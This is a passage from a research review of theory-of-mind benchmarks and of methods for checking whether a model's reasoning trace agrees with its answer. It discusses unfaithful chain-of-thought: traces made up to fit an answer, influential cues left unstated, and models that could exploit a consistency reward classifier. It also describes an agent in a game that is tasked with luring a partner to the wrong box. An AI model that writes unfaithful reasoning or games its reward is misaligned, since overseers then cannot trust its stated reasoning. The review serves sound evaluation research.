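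The game lasts 10 rounds. In each round both agents can move or turn and can show a positive or negative facial expression. In rounds 3, 6 and 9 the participant also asks Marie a question, and she answers. After the last round, the box nearer to the participant opens.

The instructions also tell Marie how far to reason about the participant's mind. At order 0 she follows her own preferences without considering how the participant will interpret her behaviour. At order 1 she tries to influence what the participant believes. This gives four conditions, with 50 trials in each:

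| Mode | Order | Expected outcome | Score of PCM-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0 | Participant finds the reward | 0.90 |
| Cooperative | 1 | Participant finds the reward | 0.84 |
| Competitive | 0 | Participant finds it, because Marie walks to it herself | 0.92 |
| Competitive | 1 | Marie lures the participant to the wrong box | 0.70 |

PCM-LLM is a system with an explicit belief module. The score is the share of the $N$ trials in a condition that end as expected:

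$$\text{TOCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[p_i = y_c],$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the participant ends up at the reward, −1 at the wrong box and 0 at neither, and $y_c$ is the expected result. Choosing a box at random would give about 0.5, while never reaching a box gives 0.

None of the 11 multimodal models scored reliably above 0.5 in any condition. Three barely moved, and several others tended to go to the same box regardless of where the reward was. All were open models with at most 15 billion parameters, so the results do not show how larger or closed models would do.

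Yan and colleagues identify two failures. Most models playing Marie did not signal consistently through movement and gaze, and when the signals were clear, the participant did not follow them. In cooperative mode, for example, InternVL3.5-14B moved towards the reward and looked at it about as consistently as PCM-LLM did, but the participant's choices were almost unrelated to these signals. Speech did not always help either. In one trial with Qwen3-VL-8B, Marie said that the treasure was in the light box and the participant acknowledged this, but the participant's recorded preferences did not change and it stepped towards the dark box.

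PCM-LLM was the only system to overcome both problems. Its language model handles the conversation, while a separate program tracks both agents' beliefs and preferences and plans their movements and expressions. In one competitive trial, Marie approached the correct box with a negative expression, as if she disliked it. She later said she preferred the other box, and the participant chose that one.

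Yan and colleagues suggest that an explicit link between belief and action may be enough for this task. But PCM-LLM also has a planner and built-in rules for interpreting expressions, and it apparently controlled both agents, so the participant was well equipped to read Marie's signals. PCM-LLM's success shows that the task is solvable. To show that the belief module is responsible for that success, Yan and colleagues would have to remove only that module. Training two InternVL models to imitate PCM-LLM's individual actions made them worse in cooperative mode.

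MOSAIC is also a weak test of vision, because the agents receive everyone's position as text. Replacing the images with blank ones had no consistent effect on the scores of the two models tested this way, and it made InternVL3.5-8B's signals clearer in cooperative mode. There are no human scores for comparison.

### Telling teammates what they need to know

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 300 household tasks, most of them for three agents. The agents have access to different rooms and different private information, and can send only a few messages. They act by writing commands such as "open the fridge", and the paper describes no image input, so this is evidence about text-based models in a simulated 3D home.

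The tasks use the notation $K_a(\phi)$ for "agent $a$ knows $\phi$", which is true if $a$ has observed $\phi$ or received a message about it. If $\phi$ is "the bowl is on the table", then $K_a(K_b(\phi))$ means that $a$ knows that $b$ knows where the bowl is. Tasks have up to three such layers. A team succeeds if every object ends up in the right state. Afterwards, the agents answer questions about what their teammates know. The table gives average scores for single runs:

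| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Reporting | Hard tasks: acting | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of the seven models they tested solved any hard task in all three attempts, while the models averaged 45.0% on reporting. But with success rates of 3% to 8% per attempt, three successes on the same task would be very unlikely. The scores also appear to cover only 40 tasks of each kind.

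The gap on the hard tasks comes partly from how Juneja and colleagues produced them. An AI agent wrote the tasks, and 90% of the examples it worked from were tasks that current models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard tasks. This selected for failures in acting but not in reporting. All four models in the table were better at reporting on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so their questions were probably easier. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models were better at acting than at reporting.

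In one failure, agent 0 knows that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen, a room it cannot enter. It does not tell its teammates for 15 turns while it does other jobs. Meanwhile, agent 1 guesses that the frame belongs on cabinet 40 and sends agent 2 to put it there. Agent 0 sends the right number only when the episode is almost over. It may not have realised that its teammates lacked this information, or it may have realised this and set the wrong priorities.

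Juneja and colleagues attribute 37 of 40 failures to poor coordination over who knew what, but some of these could have other explanations. In eight cases, an agent did something, such as opening a fridge, without making sure that a teammate knew. Only the physical result counts towards success, so this may not have caused the failure. In another case, an agent closed a fridge that the team needed open, because its private instructions required the fridge to be closed. The cause could be conflicting instructions rather than a misunderstanding of its teammates.

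### Understanding, planning or format?

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, these failures largely reflect poor planning, awkward output formats or weak models rather than a missing understanding of others. Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B which move its partner was about to make, so it had nothing to infer about its partner and only had to work out which move would win. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, nearly three times that of the simple learning program. Without the record of earlier rounds, its regret rose to about 1.3, worse than random play.

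Riemer and colleagues argue that anyone deciding how much autonomy to give a model needs to know how it will act. That is a good reason to test behaviour, whatever the cause of a failure, but it does not make a failure to counter Rock evidence about whether the model understands minds.

Difficulty with planning or answer format explains less of the SimpleToM results, because the model only has to choose between two actions. Limited capability doesn't fully explain them either, since GPT-5 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at predicting what people will do, although o1-preview reached 84.1%. The large effect of the reminder suggests that the models can draw the right conclusion but often fail to recognize that it depends on what someone knows. Recognizing this is arguably part of understanding others.

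In EnactToM, answer format and missing data probably affected some models' scores. The questions about teammates' knowledge require answers in a strict code-like form, and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0% on these questions in the standard tasks but 36.7% in the hard ones. Some of the model's runs were also missing and counted as failures.

Juneja and colleagues tried to rule out problems with physical actions by keeping only tasks that agents could solve when everyone had all the private information. But giving everyone that information also removes the need to plan who should tell whom. When the researchers let the private information include instructions on how to coordinate, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. The tasks were not exactly the same, but the agents still failed more often than not, so tracking what teammates know is unlikely to be the only difficulty. A better control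 would tell each agent what its teammates know while keeping the limits on messages. If the agents then succeeded, their main problem would be tracking what others know, but if they still failed, it would more likely be planning.

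## How are contradictions between reasoning and answer detected, and what do they show?

Researchers detect contradictions by asking a model about the same belief in several ways, checking whether its answer follows from its reasoning trace, and comparing the trace with the image. In about 8% to 30% of cases, depending on the test, 7-billion-parameter multimodal models trained with standard reinforcement learning gave answers that their reasoning did not support. These were general image and video tests, and most evidence on theory-of-mind reasoning comes from text. A contradiction shows that something went wrong, but finding the cause takes a further test.

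### One belief, six questions

An early check of this kind comes from Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, which uses 256 written conversations. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee while Linda tells the others that her new dog is a golden retriever. The model then answers six types of question about this one piece of information:

- What breed would Kailey think the dog is? (in the model's own words)
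- The same question with two options
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? (a list)
- Does each person know the correct answer? (yes or no)
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? (a list)
- Does each person know this? (yes or no)

All six questions depend on who heard Linda. If a model answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed, but then lists her among the people who do, it is not using a consistent record of what she heard. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model answers some of these questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning.

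A set counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct. GPT-4 with a chain-of-thought prompt got 26.6% of the sets right, and GPT-3.5 got 3.7%. People got 28 of 32 sets right, although they answered only three of the six question types. After training on the test, a small model, Flan-T5-XL, reached about the human level on individual question types but got only 53.7% of complete sets right.

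This score makes models look more contradictory than they are. A model that gets each of six questions right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right only 26% of the time. Comparing a model's answers about the same character measures contradiction more directly. GPT-4's answers about who knew the information agreed for 66.8% of the characters, and for 73.4% with a chain of thought. For Llama-2 70B, a chain of thought reduced agreement from 43.3% to 24.3%. Some of the disagreement may be unrelated to theory of mind, since two of the question types require the model to find the breed first and two others supply it.

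### Writing down every belief

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, took a different approach. In a separate prompt that does not include the test questions, a model lists the facts of a written story, what each character believes, and what each character believes about the others' beliefs. The test covers 895 short stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, which contain 22,343 items, and GPT-5 matches each model's list to them. The score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's items that match the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference that the model covered:

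$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a model lists 10 items, 8 of them match, and the reference has 20, then $P$ is 0.8, $R$ is 0.4 and $F_1$ is 0.53.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the nine models on both the lists ($F_1$ of 61.6%) and the questions (80.7% correct). It was much better at listing facts (78.5%) than at listing what characters believed about the world (52.9%). Gemma 3 27B came second on the lists but last on the questions. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that the two tests capture different things, but this conclusion depends largely on Gemma's results. The other eight models rank similarly on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

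Individual contradictions are more revealing. In one story, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box on a terrace. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama-3.3 70B answered all six questions correctly, including where Xiao Gang expects Zhang Wei to look (in the box). But according to its list, Xiao Gang believes that Zhang Wei knows about the move. If he believed that, he would expect Zhang Wei to look in the drawer.

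Other errors in the lists may come from the format. In one case, a man jokes that his friend Xiuya's huge dog is an elephant. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered that he was joking, but listed "Xiuya has an elephant" among his beliefs. It also listed his belief that she has a dog, so it may just have copied his remark into the list.

The overall scores are hard to interpret, because a model can leave a belief out of its list that it would use correctly in an answer. The scores also depend on the judge, and rose by 14 to 19 points when Llama-3.3 70B replaced GPT-5. Even Claude's lists had an $F_1$ of only 72.9% when Bawatneh and colleagues compared them with lists written by people. Each model produced its list and its answers separately, so an error in the list does not show what led to an answer.

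### Recovering the answer from the trace

To find out how much of an answer is in the reasoning itself, one can give the trace to another model. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, did this with text-only Qwen2.5 models after reinforcement learning. They gave the traces to GPT-4o-mini, which then answered the same questions about fourth-order beliefs:

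| What GPT-4o-mini received | Its accuracy |
|---|---|
| No trace | 30.5% |
| Traces from the 3-billion-parameter model | 76.2% |
| The same, without the final conclusion | 55.8% |
| Traces from the 7-billion-parameter model | 91.8% |
| The same, without the final conclusion | 77.3% |

The two Qwen models' own scores were 88.2% and 94.5%. The larger model's traces therefore contained most of what is needed to reach its answers, even without the conclusion. The smaller model's steps were much less useful, so its high score probably depended on something it did not write down. An even smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, shortened its responses by 88% during training while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse".

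This test shows whether a trace is enough to reach the answer, but not whether the model needed it. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.7% after supervised training that did not teach it to write reasoning. The questions also follow the pattern of Hi-ToM, so a trace that applied Hi-ToM's known shortcut would help GPT-4o-mini as much as one that tracked every belief.

Better evidence that writing a reasoning trace can help comes from tests without a known shortcut, two of which are multimodal. Zhong and colleagues found that, on these tests, reinforcement learning with reasoning outperformed reinforcement learning without it by an average of 7%.

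### Comparing the trace with the answer

The main studies of multimodal models concern general reasoning, such as video questions, mathematics and visual puzzles. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer was consistent with the reasoning trace before it. After supervised training on worked examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers were consistent with its reasoning on 82.3% of MMVU, a test of expert knowledge with video. After further reinforcement learning, this fell to 79.7%. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, it fell from 85.2% to 81.3%. Human experts who checked 50 responses per test found similar declines.

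In a second test, Huang and colleagues kept the reasoning trace fixed, shuffled the answer options and had the model answer again. If the answer follows from the reasoning, the model should choose the same option wherever it appears. After reinforcement learning, it did so on 49.8% of MMVU and 25.6% of VideoMME, another video test, compared with 31.4% and 12.5% after supervised training. This was an improvement, although the first test had shown a decline.

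The option letters probably explain much of this. Traces often end with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". If shuffling moves the right option from C to A, a model that follows its trace literally will choose C again and fail the test. Removing the letter from the trace before shuffling would better test whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, studied four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 extracted the conclusion from each trace and compared it with the answer. The inconsistency rate is

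$$\text{IR} = \frac{N_{\text{inconsistent}}}{N_{\text{valid}}},$$

where $N_{\text{valid}}$ is the number of responses that the judge could evaluate. After reinforcement learning, the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 8% on a test of visual perception and 16% on PuzzleVQA, a test with visual puzzles. For Qwen2-VL-2B on PuzzleVQA it was 100%, although the model got 51% of the answers right. It is unlikely to have contradicted itself every time. Traces that reach no conclusion also count as inconsistent, and small models may write little or no real reasoning.

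The two studies differ on whether the reasoning or the answer is more often wrong. Huang and colleagues examined Video-R1-7B, another model trained with reinforcement learning, and found that 18.4% of its MMVU responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. Cao and colleagues found that when the trace's conclusion and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often. It is therefore not safe to assume that either the reasoning or the answer is the better guide to what a model has worked out.

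### Why rewarding only the answer allows this

Both studies used reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ gets reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes every token in an attempt, in both the reasoning and the answer, more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

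Suppose a model makes two attempts at the drawn story in which Ayla moves Murat's chocolate from the drawer to the toy box while he is outside. In the first, it reasons that Murat saw the move, but answers "drawer". In the second, it reasons correctly that he didn't see the move, but answers "toy box". If only the answer is scored, the rewards are 1 and 0 and the advantages are +1 and −1. Training reinforces the false reasoning along with the right answer, and discourages the correct reasoning along with the wrong answer.

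Cao and colleagues added a second reward, based on a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer follows from the trace. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on PuzzleVQA:

| Response | Answer reward only | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, reasoning agrees | 62.6% | 73.6% |
| Wrong answer, reasoning agrees | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| Right answer, reasoning does not support it | 12.9% | 2.9% |
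| Wrong answer, reasoning does not support it | 3.6% | 1.0% |

The share of correct answers barely changed (75.5% and 76.4%), so the reward mainly changed the accompanying reasoning. Across four models and five tests, inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 comparisons. It rose in the other three, and for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MathVista it went from 10% to 15%.

Huang and colleagues based their reward on the shuffling test, giving the full bonus to attempts that produce the right answer both before and after shuffling. Consistency between trace and answer rose from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU and from 81.3% to 87.5% on MathVista. Accuracy also improved by 2.2 points on average for video and 1.5 for mathematics.

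Such rewards make a trace agree with the answer but don't necessarily make it more faithful. A model could reach its answer the same way as before and learn to write reasoning that matches. The classifier that Cao and colleagues used was also wrong on 13% of its test examples, so a model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

### Can word overlap measure consistency?

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to other minds. Its test has 590 simulated household scenes, most of which involve a false belief. In one, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves. David moves it to the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. A model playing a helper robot has to write what it perceives, believes, desires, intends, decides and does, in that order.

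During training, a language model converts the response into short items such as "open(robot, fridge)" and compares them with reference items based on human annotations. The reward is

$$R_{\text{Mind}} = 0.2\,R_1 + 0.3\,R_2 + 0.5\,R_L,$$

where $R_1$ measures how many single items match, $R_2$ how many neighbouring pairs match, and $R_L$ the length of the longest matching sequence, allowing for gaps. A separate reward checks that all six parts are there in the right order.

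Zhang and colleagues describe $R_2$ and $R_L$ as measures of local and global consistency, but they compare the response with the reference and not the parts of the response with one another. A simplified version of the apple scene shows the difference:

| Response | Items | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | believe(Alice, table), believe(robot, fridge), open(robot, fridge), give(robot, apple) | 1.00 |
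| Alice's belief is wrong | believe(Alice, fridge), believe(robot, fridge), open(robot, fridge), give(robot, apple) | 0.73 |
| The robot tells her instead | believe(Alice, table), believe(robot, fridge), walk(robot, Alice), tell(robot, fridge) | 0.45 |

In the second response, the robot thinks Alice knows where the apple is, so it has no false belief to correct, yet it fetches the apple anyway. The third response is a sensible plan that follows from correct beliefs, but it gets a lower reward because it differs from the reference.

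The reward helped the model produce the expected actions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched about 0.2% of the reference actions before training, 10.5% after supervised training, and 15.4% with the reward added. GPT-4o matched 2.9%, and people matched 26.3%.

GPT-4o also rated the responses from 0 to 10 for whether each part followed from the previous one, whether the reasoning was complete, and whether it took the robot's perspective. This comes closer to measuring consistency, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.72 while matching only 1.4% of the actions, and people scored 8.19. The rating may therefore favour complete and fluent text over good plans. The trained model scored 8.78 without the reward and 8.87 with it, which is little evidence that the reward made the reasoning more consistent.

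### The right intention from the wrong cue

A trace can agree perfectly with the answer and still misdescribe the picture. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, showed four models 30 photographs. For each one, a model had to name what the people intended or felt, the visual cues that it had used, and what might happen next. These are the scores out of 30:

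| Model | Intention | Visual cues | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 27 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 17 | 16.5 | 16 |
| LLaVA (7B) | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

Wen and colleagues report that smaller models sometimes named the right intention but relied on the wrong cues, as when GPT-4o-mini mistook a purse for a camera. The total scores do not show how often this happened, because similar totals for intentions and cues can come from different pictures. The scoring also makes such mismatches more likely, since a misidentified object cost half a point for cues and nothing for intention. Thirty photographs, chosen because their cues were clear, are enough to show that mismatches occur but not to estimate how common they are.

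Sometimes a wrong cue did lead to a wrong conclusion. All four models mistook a cassock and stole for graduation robes and so misread the scene. None recognised that a person was trying to cheat in an exam, and they described the person as "focused" or "multitasking".

Outside theory of mind, *Journey Before Destination* (2025) checks each perceptual step of a reasoning trace against the image. The accuracy of these steps was only weakly related to whether the final answer was right.

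A stronger test is to change the evidence in the trace. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) did this with models whose traces combine text and visual information. Corrupting the visual part hardly changed the answers, but altering the text changed them considerably. The visual part was also often inaccurate even when the answer was right. If the same is true of questions about minds, a model could mention someone's glance in its reasoning without using it to reach its answer.

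### What a trace can still establish

A trace can also leave out what influenced the answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied how biasing cues in text and images affect multimodal models. The models, including those trained specifically for reasoning, rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image. Many also reasoned correctly and then abruptly switched to a different answer, which Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest could be a warning sign of hidden bias. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tested whether people and vision-language models follow the rules they state for themselves, and found that only the people did.

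Some models stop writing usable reasoning traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that further training on examples without reasoning can quickly cause this, and that final-answer scores largely fail to reveal it.

Traces are still useful evidence. If a model has written that Murat was outside when Ayla moved the chocolate, a wrong answer can't be due to a failure to notice his absence. But a model may use a detail without writing it down, so a detail's absence from the trace doesn't show that the model missed it.

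Researchers can also draw testable explanations from traces. In the Director Task, for example, Qwen's traces suggested that the model had misread the request.

### One wrong answer, four explanations

Suppose a model sees the drawn story, in which the door is shut during the move. Asked "Where will Murat go to get his chocolate?", it answers "toy box" instead of "drawer". The same wrong answer could follow four different pieces of reasoning:

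| Reasoning in the trace | Likely problem | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat watches from the doorway, so he knows about the move. | Misperception | State in text that the door is shut and Murat is outside | The answer changes to "drawer" |
| Murat is outside. The chocolate is now in the toy box, so he will go there. | Lost belief tracking | Add the same text, then add that Murat does not know about the move | Only the second addition changes the answer |
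| Murat thinks it is in the drawer, but he will eventually get it from the toy box. | Misread request | Ask which place he will open first | The answer changes to "drawer" |
| Murat thinks it is in the drawer, so he will go to the drawer. | Unfaithful trace | Keep the picture but change the conclusion of the trace | The answer stays "toy box" |

The tests are necessary because the model may have reached its answer another way and made up the reasoning to fit. If the first model still answers "toy box" after reading that the door is shut, the imagined view from the doorway probably didn't cause that answer. The model may have chosen the chocolate's real location and then invented a reason for Murat to know it.

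In the fourth case, the model could also have mixed up the option letters. To check this, a researcher can remove any letters from the trace, shuffle the options and have the model answer again. If it now chooses "drawer", it could use its reasoning. If it keeps choosing "toy box", even when the researcher changes the trace's conclusion from one place to the other, something other than the trace determines the answer.

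A model may give different answers to the same question, so researchers need to run each of these tests on many scenes, several times per scene, to tell whether altering the prompt or the trace changed the answer.

Correct answers also need testing, for example with the version in which Murat's face is at the window and the right answer is "toy box". If a model that answered "drawer" with correct reasoning also answers "drawer" here, it may have missed the face or be repeating reasoning typical of such stories. Asking who is at the window helps distinguish these explanations, because a model that names Murat has recognized him but did not use that information in its answer.
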